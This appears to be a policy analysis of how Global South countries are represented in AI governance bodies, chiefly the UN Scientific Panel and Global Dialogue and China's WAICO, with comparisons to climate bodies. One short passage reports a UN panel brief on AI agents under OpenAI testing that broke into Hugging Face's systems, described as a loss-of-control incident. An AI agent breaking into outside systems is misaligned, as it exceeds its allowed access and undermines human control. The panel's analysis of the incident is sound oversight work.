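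The UK AI Security Institute is to publish proposed standards for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami, so Britain would write the first version and other countries would respond. The announcement lists conversations with the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind and a planned one with the head of OpenAI, but it does not specify which governments Britain will consult. Burnham also offered other countries access to the institute's expertise, which could help Southern governments without their own institute judge the proposals.

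If the talks stay within the G20, the regular participants will be 19 countries, the EU and the African Union. Seven of the countries are on the Group of 77's list: Argentina, Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. That is 37 percent of the countries, the same share as in the ministers' statement in Seoul, but all seven are large economies. Kenya, Bangladesh and other smaller states would depend on an invitation as guests or, in Africa, on the African Union.

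Even that list may shrink for the first discussion, because President Trump announced in November 2025 that the United States would not invite South Africa to Miami. The African Union's seat is therefore especially important there, and its officials would need to collect the views of 55 governments on a technical text quickly.

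## The United Nations advisory body, scientific panel and Global Dialogue

All 193 UN member states have a seat in the General Assembly, and no host decides which governments to invite. Most of these states are in the Global South under any common definition. Since 2023, the UN has set up three bodies on AI: the High-level Advisory Body, which finished its work in 2024; the UN Scientific Panel, whose 40 experts assess research on AI; and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting open to every government. None of them can make binding rules. Experts from the Global South hold nearly half the panel's seats, a much larger share than in the Network or among SC 42's editors, although many of them work in the North.

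### The High-level Advisory Body

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, launched the Advisory Body in October 2023 to propose how countries should govern AI together. He chose its 39 members from government nominations and an open call, without a vote by the General Assembly. By an approximate count of nationalities, 15 came from Western Europe, North America and the other states in the same UN regional group, 12 from Asia and the Pacific, 5 from Africa, 4 from Latin America and the Caribbean, and 3 from Eastern Europe. Philip Thigo, the Kenyan envoy who later criticized the Network's membership, was one of the five African members. The co-chairs were Carme Artigas, a Spanish official, and James Manyika, a Google executive born in Zimbabwe.

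The body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, counted the countries that were party to each of seven AI initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD's principles and the Bletchley Park declaration. Seven countries were party to all of them, 68 were party to some, and 118, mostly in the Global South, were party to none. The figure of 118 is probably the most quoted number about the South's exclusion.

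The figure of 118 countries is a good rough measure of exclusion in 2024, but it depends on which initiatives were counted. One of the seven was a statement by the G7, a group of rich democracies, so no country outside the G7 could have joined them all. The advisory body also left out UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions, which have far more supporters in the Global South. That was reasonable for a count of initiatives outside the UN, but many readers have taken the figure to mean that those countries had no part in AI governance anywhere.

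The figure is also out of date. Ninety countries have since endorsed the New Delhi declaration, including many that were absent from the earlier summits. In its first report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) still cited the UN's trade and development agency for the claim that 118 countries "are not engaged in major AI governance discussions". If the New Delhi summit counts as a major discussion, that claim was no longer true by July 2026.

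### From recommendation to resolution

The Advisory Body proposed a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI. Governments agreed in September 2024 to create them as part of the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on technology, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel*. Spain and Costa Rica then led several months of negotiations over the details. The General Assembly adopted the resulting terms by consensus on August 26, 2025.

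The UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) gives developing countries several guarantees. The panel must elect one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country, and the Assembly's president must follow the same rule when appointing co-chairs for each Dialogue. The Secretary-General must consider candidates from countries at different levels of technological development, and no more than two panel members may share a nationality or an employer. Neither body's remit includes military AI.

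The nationality limit changed during negotiations. A June 2025 draft (United Nations, 2025) allowed at most two members per nationality. The July draft (United Nations, 2025) replaced this with a limit of two per affiliation, which would have allowed ten Americans from ten universities. The final text includes both limits. The nationality limit matters a lot for the South because a panel chosen only on research records would probably have been made up mostly of Americans and Chinese.

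### Choosing the members

The UN accepted applications for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI from September 25 to October 31, 2025. According to the panel's *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, or about 65 for each seat. The ITU, UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies reviewed the applications, Secretary-General Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. He recommended 40 people to the General Assembly on February 4, 2026.

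Governments could nominate candidates, and the rules required the Secretary-General to give those nominations "due consideration". Governments could also vote on the final list, but only as a whole, so UN officials held most of the power to choose. This protected the panel from bargaining between foreign ministries, but it gave Southern governments little control over who would speak from experience of their regions.

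### The vote in the General Assembly

The Assembly approved the list on February 12 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against it, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. The Assembly held a vote only because the United States asked for one, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.

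The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and urged the organization to focus on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. AP reports that the United States also objected because it would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and because it was concerned about the "non-transparent way" in which the UN had chosen the panel's members.

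The first two American objections seem weak, since the panel can only summarize research and has no authority to take over. The complaint about transparency is stronger. The UN published its criteria and the number of applicants, but it appears not to have published a shortlist or explained why it chose these 40 people over the other applicants.

Ukraine supported the panel but objected to its Russian member, Andrei Neznamov. The Ukrainian delegate said Neznamov's ties to Russian institutions, including a management role at a leading state-owned bank, might create a conflict of interest. The bank is Sberbank, where Neznamov is a managing director responsible for "human-centric AI".

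The vote cut across the North-South divide. American allies in Europe and Asia supported the list, as did Russia and China, while Paraguay and Tunisia both belong to the Group of 77. Uruguay, speaking for the Group, regretted that anyone had called a vote. China asked the panel to treat capacity-building as a core issue. Britain's delegate urged the members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports and handling disagreements.

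### Who the 40 members are

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* page lists each member's nationality and main posts. The table groups the members by the UN's five regional groups and compares the panel with the Advisory Body.

| UN regional group | UN member states | Advisory Body (approximate) | UN Scientific Panel | Share of panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 5 | 8 | 20% |
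| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 12 | 10 | 25% |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 3 | 3 | 8% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 4 | 4 | 10% |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 15 | 15 | 38% |

Africa gained the most in the change from the advisory body to the scientific panel. The Western group still has the most members. It holds more than a third of the seats but makes up 15 percent of the states, so the resolution's "balanced geographic representation" does not mean seats in proportion to the number of countries. Latin America and the Caribbean have only four members, from Brazil, Chile, Mexico, and Saint Kitts and Nevis. No member comes from the Pacific islands.

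Nineteen of the scientific panel's 40 members (48 percent) come from countries on the Group of 77's list, or 17 without China's two. Under the World Bank's income groups for the year to June 2026, roughly 23 members come from high-income countries, 8 from upper-middle-income, 6 from lower-middle-income and 3 from low-income countries (Burkina Faso, Ethiopia and Uganda). Counting every country below high income as Southern gives a slightly lower total of about 17 members (43 percent), or 15 without China.

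The workplace count is lower again. At least six of the 19 members from Group of 77 countries have their main post at a Northern university:

- Tegawendé Bissyandé of Burkina Faso, at the University of Luxembourg
- Adji Bousso Dieng of Senegal, at Princeton
- Mennatallah El-Assady of Egypt, at ETH Zürich
- Hoda Heidari of Iran, at Carnegie Mellon
- Rita Orji of Nigeria, at Dalhousie in Canada
- Alvitta Ottley of Saint Kitts and Nevis, at Washington University in St. Louis

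Excluding them, 13 members, or about a third of the panel, are both from the South and based there. Some of the 13 are hard to classify. Girmaw Abebe Tadesse works in Kenya, but for Microsoft, and Tuka Alhanai works at New York University's campus in Abu Dhabi. Of the eight African members, only Vukosi Marivate in Pretoria and Joyce Nakatumba Nabende in Kampala have their main post at an African university.

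A researcher can hold a post abroad and still work at home. Bissyandé also co-founded an AI center in Ouagadougou, and told AI4D (2026), a program that supports African AI laboratories, that holding both positions was a privilege. He promised to push for assessments that center "the lived realities of developing countries". Still, a panel with more members like Marivate and Nabende would do more to strengthen Southern institutions.

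### Chairs, money and staff

At their first meeting, on March 3, 2026, the members elected Yoshua Bengio of Canada, who also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, and Maria Ressa of the Philippines, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Ressa fills the place reserved for a developing country. According to Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance, Investment*, she is also a professor at Columbia University in New York and a citizen of both the Philippines and the United States. The UN counts her only as Filipino. If it counted second citizenships, the United States would have three members, one over the limit.

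Ressa is nonetheless well qualified for the role. She co-founded the news site Rappler in Manila and has spent years documenting how online platforms spread lies in Philippine politics.

The General Assembly gave the panel no new budget, but told the Secretary-General to support it from existing resources and invited voluntary contributions, including travel support for people from developing countries. The donors listed in July 2026 were the Omidyar Network Fund, an American philanthropic organization, and the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, none of which is in the Global South.

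Amandeep Singh Gill, an Indian diplomat and the UN's envoy for digital technologies, coordinates the secretariat. Three people from the United Nations University help edit and draft, and nine rapporteurs come from other UN agencies and departments. The drafting staff answer to the panel on the substance of its texts, and UN officials do not review or approve the findings. Panel members have promised not to take instructions from any government.

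This is a small staff for a report on all of AI. Several people at Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded, also contributed to the first report. Members backed by a large laboratory can probably get more done between meetings than those without one, which would favor the North even though all 40 have equal seats.

### What the panel has published

By December 2026, the panel had published a preliminary report and two shorter thematic briefs. The report came out on July 1, after a three-day in-person meeting and more than 60 online meetings. It covers seven areas, including the state of AI science and child safety. Its main warning is that AI's abilities are growing faster than the safeguards.

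The members treat the gap between rich and poor countries as more than a lack of access. They estimate that in 2025 the United States had 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, China 15 percent and all other countries 10 percent. They argue that a country that relies on foreign models can lose practical control over standards and safeguards even if its citizens use AI every day. Their suggestions include national and regional safety institutes and closer attention to local patterns of misuse. Their example of such misuse, a scam in East Africa that uses mobile money and a local language, resembles the fraud tasks that Kenya's institute wrote for the Network.

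The members did not recommend specific policies. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, report that the co-chairs thought doing so would politicize the evidence. Some choices in the report are still political. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, criticizes the report's definition of AI for leaving out the people who develop and train the systems. He concedes that a later passage blames harm mainly on design and deployment decisions, but fears that governments will copy the definition. That would be a particular problem for countries that use foreign systems and need to know which company to hold responsible.

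The summary of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* is available in all six official UN languages, but the report's page offers the full text only in English and French. An official in Bolivia or Yemen who reads neither language has to rely on the summary.

The first brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, published on September 21, examines how AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the panel's press release about the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), members warn that stopping this incident does not show that people can keep control of more capable agents.

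The second brief, published in November, covers how countries can build their own AI capacity. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reports that the members describe three routes, which are using existing systems, adapting openly available models, and building new ones. They found that good local data can be reused more widely than any other investment but currently attracts the least money. They also say countries can use test sets written with native speakers to check systems in their own languages, according to the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*.

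The brief appeared just before a special summit on AI safety that Barbados and the UN co-hosted in Bridgetown on November 23. Few small states have hosted such a meeting, and a country of about 280,000 people could hardly have produced a brief like this alone.

### Regional balance and expertise

People often worry that UN panels leave out better-qualified people by choosing members by region. American and Chinese institutions produced 94 (88 percent) of the 107 notable AI models counted in the panel's report for 2025, but the two countries have only 4 of the 40 seats. Nobody on the panel works for OpenAI or Anthropic. Many members specialize in subjects such as children's rights, health data or space radiation, and only a few of the published biographies mention AI safety or alignment. On this view, a smaller group of specialists would give governments a more reliable account of the most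 dangerous systems.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, a former AI negotiator for the Group of 77, calls the balance between scientific credibility and political legitimacy a "fragile equilibrium" and warns that institutions wither when they lose it. A related concern is that such a varied group may struggle to agree. Gill, quoted in Global Issues' *AI 'moving at the speed of light' warns Guterres* (2026), answered that scientists from both sides worked together even during the Cold War.

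With 65 people competing for each seat, the UN could probably meet its regional targets without accepting weak candidates. The nationality limit also excludes less expertise than it seems to. Eight members hold posts at American universities or have retired from them, but only two of them sit as Americans. The panel also includes staff of Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce.

Regional knowledge is also a form of expertise. Marivate co-founded Masakhane and knows much more about how models fail in African languages than most people at the leading companies. A panel assessing AI's effects on health, work and elections in 193 countries needs such people as much as it needs specialists in model training. The panel may also consult outside experts when its members know too little.

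The panel's short record so far supports this reply. Its members published a technical brief on loss of control within months of the incident the brief describes, so their mix of backgrounds did not keep them from addressing the subject. Bengio and a few other specialists may have done most of that work, but there is no public account of who drafted what. The careless use of the 118 figure was an error about governance rather than AI, so more computer scientists would probably not have caught it.

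The objection would be stronger if the UN gave each region seats in proportion to its number of states, which would leave the Western group with about 6 seats instead of 15. The lack of time and staff looks like a bigger threat to quality than the current regional mix.

### The first Global Dialogue

The first full session of the Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports over 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives higher figures of more than 170 countries and 4,200 participants. Even by the lower count, far more countries took part than endorsed any of the AI summits' declarations.

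Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, co-chaired the meeting. Under the resolution, the co-chairs choose the main topics and write the summary. El Salvador therefore helped set the agenda at a meeting of most of the world's governments. A small state would have little chance of such a role in SC 42 or at a G20 summit.

Tanner and colleagues describe the preparations, which lasted six months and drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. Most of the other groups, which included companies and civil society, put safety first. The published ranking does not separate Northern from Southern governments, so it is unclear whether Southern governments were responsible for the difference.

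Guterres opened the session by calling for a global system to govern AI. He also asked for secure access to AI for developing countries, a pledge on child safety, and renewable power for all AI data centers by 2030. Roberto Viola of the European Commission spoke for the EU, stressing the need for independent science and warning against a race to the bottom. Although the United States had voted against the panel five months earlier, it sent a working-level representative, White House adviser Katie Strickland, who spoke about growth and the adoption of AI.

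The only formal outcome was the co-chairs' summary, which binds nobody. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page lists four areas in which López and Tammsaar saw agreement emerging:

1. AI can help development, provided that countries weigh the risks and build capacity as well as access.
2. Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions decide which countries can develop and govern AI, so they need sustained investment.
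3. Governments and developers must respect human rights throughout a system's life, and protect children in particular.
4. No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is well placed to bring them together.

The second area is plainly a priority for Southern governments. The text states it clearly but does not say who will pay for it. In *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026), the South Centre, an intergovernmental organization of developing countries, asked for financing and measurable progress to support commitments that governments had already made.

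At a discussion later in July, which Tanner and colleagues summarize, some participants saw the meeting as the first real chance for Southern governments to shape AI governance. Others found it abstract and could not see what would follow.

### Criticism from Southern civil society

Two alliances of civil society groups had set out much larger demands three days before the session. In their view, a few American and Chinese companies dominate AI, while communities in the South supply the minerals, energy, water and poorly paid data work. The Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance's *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* says that the emerging AI order "lacks legitimacy" and that the many summits have failed to tackle the causes. They asked governments to commit to five things:

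- an end to what they call AI extractivism
- common but differentiated responsibilities, a principle from climate talks under which richer countries take on more of a shared duty
- action against corporate impunity in the data and AI industries
- rules on data that make its benefits fairer worldwide
- investment in public computing power for the whole world

The co-chairs' four areas come close to the last demand and touch on human rights, but they do not include company liability, the pay of data workers or a greater duty for rich countries. These omissions are unsurprising because the summary had to describe common ground between the United States, China and the European Union. The presence of Southern governments did not put these groups' main complaints on the list. Many of those governments want data centers and foreign investment, and may be reluctant to antagonize the companies that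 provide them.

Raman Jit Singh Chima spoke in Geneva for the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), an international network of civil society groups. In *APC's keynote address at the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026*, Chima (2026) told governments that he felt "a bit uneasy". He argued that they were still working out how to govern the internet fairly and were now under pressure to design a separate structure for AI. He wanted them to build on existing UN forums in which civil society already takes part.

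The Dialogue's second session is due in New York in May 2027 and could produce more than a summary. Its co-chairs are to hold talks between governments on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance, which will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact. At that review, the General Assembly may also decide whether to continue the panel and the Dialogue. Southern states have enough votes to keep both going over American objections, but the panel relies partly on voluntary contributions, and the only governments that have contributed so far are rich.

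## The World AI Cooperation Organization

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is an intergovernmental body headquartered in Shanghai. China proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement on July 16, 2026, ten days after the UN's Global Dialogue opened in Geneva. By November it had 38 founding members, most of them in the Global South. It has a larger share of Southern members than the Network, SC 42 or the UN Scientific Panel, but it has barely begun to operate.

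### From proposal to signing

The Chinese government proposed the organization on July 26, 2025, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026), which presents the proposal as a response to the Global South's call to close the digital divide. The World AI Conference in Shanghai released *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Xinhua, 2025) the same day. The plan describes AI as "an international public good".

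President Xi Jinping promoted the idea at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in South Korea that November. In June 2026, Chinese officials said they were stepping up preparations and that everyone was welcome to join, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). Before the day of the signing, no country had formally announced that it would join, as Stan (2026) points out in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*. That makes it hard to tell how much of the agreement the other 28 governments wrote.

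Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended. Xi announced the new organization the next day at the opening of the 2026 conference. Official representatives of 102 countries and international organizations came, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026), so many governments probably attended without signing.

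Eight more countries signed on July 30 and 31: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. Ministers signed for Brunei and Togo, and diplomats in China signed for the other six, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). These eight also count as founding members, although the text was already finished when they signed.

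### The members

The eight later signatures brought the total to 37. On November 9, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun put it at 38, according to the Xinhua report *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026). The table groups 37 of the members by region and names 20 of them.

| Region | Members | Including |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 13 | Lesotho, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Asia | 16 | Brunei, China, Indonesia, Iran, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Vietnam |
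| Eastern Europe and the Caucasus | 4 | Belarus, Georgia, Russia, Serbia |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 | Brazil, Cuba, Dominica, Venezuela |

At least 24 of the 37 WAICO countries (65 percent) are on the Group of 77's list, or 23 excluding China. The share was 47 percent among the countries that endorsed the New Delhi declaration and 48 percent on the UN Scientific Panel. WAICO's share is close to the Group's share of UN membership, about 69 percent.

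Classifying the countries by income gives a similar result. Under the World Bank's income groups for the year to June 2026, ten of the 20 named countries are upper-middle-income and five are lower-middle-income. Sudan and Togo are low-income, Brunei and Russia are high-income, and the Bank does not classify Venezuela. Belarus, Georgia, Kazakhstan and Serbia do not belong to the Group of 77 but count as Southern by income. Russia does not count as Southern by either test.

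None of the 37 is in Western Europe, and the United States has not joined. WAICO therefore does not include most of the governments that run the Network, so its members cannot use it to question those governments about their tests or companies.

### What the agreement provides

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs summarizes the agreement in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026). WAICO is an independent organization that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Its task is to promote international cooperation and global governance on AI, and to keep the technology developing in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". The summary lists no political condition for joining. Guo said in November that China hoped more countries would join.

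RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a telecommunications body of former Soviet states, lists wider access to AI technologies and services and the promotion of safe and ethical AI among the organization's aims. Forum Macao's *Brazil and China among founding members of international organisation for AI co-operation* (2026), from a body that links China with Portuguese-speaking countries, adds technological exchange and joint research. Joint research is the most obvious way for Southern scientists to take part, since the seats belong to governments.

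Safety is thus part of WAICO's mandate, but the ministry's summary does not mention any power to test models, investigate accidents or require anything of developers. Guo spoke of practical cooperation and training for countries of the Global South as next steps, so development will probably take priority over safety, at least at first.

WAICO could still do useful safety work. The Network's trials left out Arabic, Portuguese and Spanish, and relied on graders in Canada for Farsi. WAICO's members include Sudan (Arabic), Brazil (Portuguese), Cuba and Venezuela (Spanish), and Iran (Farsi). It could recruit native speakers there who also know local law and local scams, though there is no sign yet that it plans to.

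The ministry's summary does not cover votes, dues or the appointment of staff, which will largely decide how much a seat is worth. Two development banks in China show how far such rules can differ:

- **The New Development Bank** has its headquarters in Shanghai. Its five founders (Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa) hold equal shares and equal votes, and the presidency rotates among them.
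- **The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank** has its headquarters in Beijing. Votes depend mostly on capital. China holds a little over a quarter of them, enough to block major decisions, which need a three-quarters majority.

If WAICO resembles the first bank and gives each member one vote, its 13 African members will have about a third of the total. If votes depend on contributions, they may have almost none. Even with equal votes, the people who write the drafts would have most of the influence, as they do in SC 42. In a small organization, the permanent staff often write the drafts. If those staff were officials on loan from Chinese ministries, Lesotho's delegate would be left commenting on other people's texts, much as Uganda's standards bureau does in SC 42.

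### Ratification and first activities

China's legislature voted to ratify the agreement on November 6, 2026, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) reports that China was the first member to do so. Signing such a treaty shows that a government intends to join, but ratification normally binds it. Some of the 38 will need time to ratify. In Brazil, for example, Congress has to approve the treaty first.

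Three days after the vote, Guo was still talking about preparations and promised to turn WAICO into a working organization. He did not mention any project that it had started. By contrast, the Network ran its first joint trial in the month it launched, though its members already had staff and test methods. *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), an article in the state-run Economic Daily (经济日报), praised China for ratifying in less than four months and described developing countries as badly under-represented in AI governance. That description is fair for most of the bodies that test AI and write standards for it. The quick ratification is stronger evidence of China's commitment than of other countries'.

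### Why countries joined

China gave the fullest account of its reasons for supporting WAICO. Xi described the organization as an answer to the call of the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). China also has commercial reasons. Xinhua values the country's core AI industries at more than 1.2 trillion yuan (about $175 billion) in 2025, and an organization that spreads access to AI among 37 other countries could bring Chinese companies many new customers.

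Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, was the most enthusiastic of the other leaders. He thanked China for its leadership and said WAICO could become a leading institution in shaping the future of AI. Kazakhstan's choice of signatory is consistent with his enthusiasm, since Zhaslan Madiyev is a deputy prime minister whose portfolio includes AI. Kazakhstan also has few other ways to take part in AI governance. It is not in the Network and did not attend the Bletchley Park summit.

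Brazil's reasons for joining are less clear. Esther Dweck, the minister responsible for public administration, signed for Brazil. *Brazil Joins China-Led AI Body WAICO as US Stays Out* (Silva, 2026) interprets membership as a hedge between the United States and China. Brazil's other choices support this reading. It took part at Bletchley Park, endorsed the New Delhi declaration and votes in SC 42, so WAICO adds to its Western ties rather than replacing them.

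Indonesia has a similar record. It attended the Bletchley Park summit, endorsed the New Delhi text, and sent its coordinating minister for economic affairs, Airlangga Hartarto, to Shanghai. Sending an economic minister suggests that Indonesia was more interested in investment and technology than in safety, though the choice may have depended as much on who was free to travel.

Pakistan sent its deputy prime minister and foreign minister, Ishaq Dar. It did not endorse the declaration from the summit India hosted, but signed the Chinese agreement on the first day. Pakistan has long been close to China and hostile to India, so its choice probably had as much to do with diplomacy as with AI.

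The decision to join may have been simpler for the smallest members, such as Dominica, which has fewer than 75,000 people, and Lesotho, which has about two million. Neither was at Bletchley Park or has a seat in the Network, and they gave up little by signing. Small states are rarely founding members of AI bodies. The Chinese embassy in Maseru formally congratulated Lesotho on becoming one, according to Lesotho Tribune's *Lesotho joins WAICO as founding member* (2026).

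### Why India stayed out

India is the most important Southern country outside WAICO. An opinion article, The Week's *The geopolitics of AI* (2026), suggests that security concerns and India's other alignments may explain why it has not joined. It warns that India could lose influence over AI rules because many of its partners in BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, have joined. Brazil, China, Indonesia, Iran and Russia belong to both groups.

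These motives are guesses, but India's record narrows them down. India has joined organizations with headquarters in China before. It helped found the New Development Bank, whose first president was Indian, and it is the second-largest shareholder in the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. It got a strong formal position in both. WAICO was China's project from the start, and India would have been one of dozens of members.

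India also had less need of WAICO than a country like Togo, which had no alternative of its own. India's summit, five months before the signing in Shanghai, had launched several platforms for sharing AI tools, and joining WAICO would have meant supporting a competitor to them.

### A seat without a test of values

Supporters of WAICO can point to the states that other bodies left out. The American institute's aim of countering authoritarian influence through the Network amounts to a test of values that many Southern governments could not pass and others would resent having to take. WAICO's members include an elected government in Brazil, a one-party state in Laos and a government at war in Sudan, so China clearly did not select them by political system.

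Guterres gave this view some support in Shanghai, where he told the conference that "every nation needs a seat at the table" and warned against leaving AI to a handful of countries or companies. He had used the same line in Geneva eleven days earlier, so it was not a special endorsement of WAICO. Still, his presence made it easier for a government to sign without appearing to choose China over the UN.

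WAICO's openness to governments with poor human rights records may make it harder for the organization to study how states use AI to watch or censor people. Segun and colleagues list threats to democracy and human rights among Africa's main AI risks, and some WAICO members would have good reason to keep that subject off the agenda. People who face such surveillance could therefore get little protection from their government's membership.

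### One dependence for another

In *The Politics of Inevitability* (The Global, 2026), Emrys Schoemaker of the Geneva Graduate Institute argues against relying on any of the large powers. He describes a fortnight in July 2026 in which poorer states faced several competing offers. The UN held its Dialogue, China launched WAICO, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an industry-funded American standards body to vet frontier models. The background to these offers was Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chips, computing power and critical minerals that is open only to political allies.

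Schoemaker argues that Europe can at least try to build its own technology, whereas a state with few resources has to "accept this patron or that one". Each time such a state joins one of these projects, it also lends legitimacy to the power behind it. He thinks poorer states should work together regionally instead.

The argument is persuasive about technology. A ministry that builds its services on Chinese cloud computing and has Chinese engineers maintain them will find it expensive to leave, however it votes in Shanghai. But Schoemaker may underrate the value of a second patron. Even though China has much less AI computing power than the United States, a country that can buy from both can bargain better than one that can buy only from the Americans. It can do this only while both powers tolerate it, and an alliance like Pax Silica could make it much harder for Brazil or Indonesia to keep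 buying from both.

SC 42, the Network and the African Hub also depend on one or two rich countries for staff, coordination or money. WAICO would differ from them if one country were its proposer, host and main funder. China is already the proposer and host. If it also pays most of the budget, members will hesitate to oppose China, even with equal votes.

Regional groups within WAICO could reduce that risk. Brunei, Indonesia, Laos and Vietnam belong to ASEAN and could agree on positions before WAICO meets, and the 13 African members could do the same through the African Union. A good early test would be for one of these groups to ask WAICO to evaluate a Chinese model in their languages and publish the results, including any that reflect badly on the developer.

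## How climate bodies include poorer countries

Poorer countries have bargained in groups over climate change for more than three decades, far longer than any AI body has existed. Three climate bodies have detailed rules for including them. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has 195 member states, assesses research. Governments negotiate agreements at the UN climate talks, held under the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC). The Green Climate Fund pays for projects in developing countries.

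### Regional seats and paired chairs

A 34-member bureau leads the IPCC, and its most important power is choosing who writes the reports. Governments nominate candidates and elect them by secret ballot, with one vote per country. Under the election rules of the IPCC (2023), six regions share 33 seats, and the chair represents no region.

| Region | Member states | Bureau seats | Northern states in the region |
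|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 7 | None |
| Asia | 32 | 6 | Japan, South Korea |
| South America | 12 | 4 | None |
| North and Central America, Caribbean | 23 | 4 | Canada, United States |
| South-West Pacific | 22 | 4 | Australia, New Zealand |
| Europe | 52 | 8 | Most members |

Once a region has filled its seats, its other candidates drop off the ballot. Each round of the 2023 election could therefore change who was eligible in the next, and countries kept renominating people for other posts, according to IISD's *IPCC elects new chair, bureaux to guide its work*. The regional quotas guarantee Southern states only the 11 seats for Africa and South America, and they reserve none for small islands.

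A second rule covers the IPCC's working groups, which deal with the physical science, the impacts of climate change, and ways to cut emissions. Each group has two co-chairs, and at least one must come from a developing country. The UN Scientific Panel on AI has a similar rule. The developing-country co-chairs elected in 2023 come from China, Malaysia and Singapore, though Singapore counts as part of the Global South only on the Group of 77's list. The IPCC met its rule without a co-chair from Africa, Latin America or a low-income country.

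One co-chair in each group must also come from a country ready to host the group's technical support unit, the staff who organize the drafting. Hosting is expensive, so the host is often a rich country, and its co-chair may have more help nearby.

The bureau must also consider regional balance when it picks authors. *Participant Diversity* describes a guideline that author teams should have at least one member from a developing country, and normally two or more. There is no quota for the reports as a whole.

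### Travel money

The IPCC does not pay its authors, and most have to find their own travel money. A trust fund covers travel for people from developing countries and from "economies in transition", mainly former communist states. Most of the fund's money is spent on this travel. Governments contribute to the fund voluntarily, and in 2025 it spent 6.9 million Swiss francs and received 3.8 million, according to the IPCC (2026). Its cash balance fell to 14.7 million, which would last less than five years if the shortfall stayed the same.

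Inside Climate News' *Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch* links the decline to the loss of American money and uneven support from other countries. The Pacific news agency PINA reported that by June 2026 the IPCC had received only 19 percent of that year's budget. A few wealthy governments could easily fill the gap, since the IPCC costs about $9 million a year.

The UN climate talks have a similar fund, which pays for a small number of delegates from each eligible country. In the first half of 2026 it received $1.89 million, all from Australia, Austria and Germany, according to the UNFCCC (2026). Divided among the 135 developing countries in the talks, that is about $14,000 each, perhaps enough for two or three long trips. Rich countries can send dozens of people to the same meeting, which helps when negotiators are discussing many texts at once.

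### Who writes the IPCC's reports

The Southern share of IPCC authors has roughly quadrupled since 1990. The IPCC (2025) chose 664 people from 3,771 nominees for its seventh assessment and counted 51 percent of them as coming from developing countries and economies in transition. *IPCC's seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south* (Tandon, 2025), an analysis for the news site Carbon Brief, puts the Southern share at 42 percent, based on the country where each author works. It counts all of Asia except Japan as Southern, including Singapore and South Korea.

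| Assessment | Authors working in the South (Tandon) | Authors from developing countries and economies in transition (IPCC) |
|---|---|---|
| First, 1990 | 10–11% | No comparable figure |
| Fifth, 2013–14 | No figure given | About 30% |
| Sixth, 2021–23 | 38% | 44% |
| Seventh, in progress | 42% | 51% |

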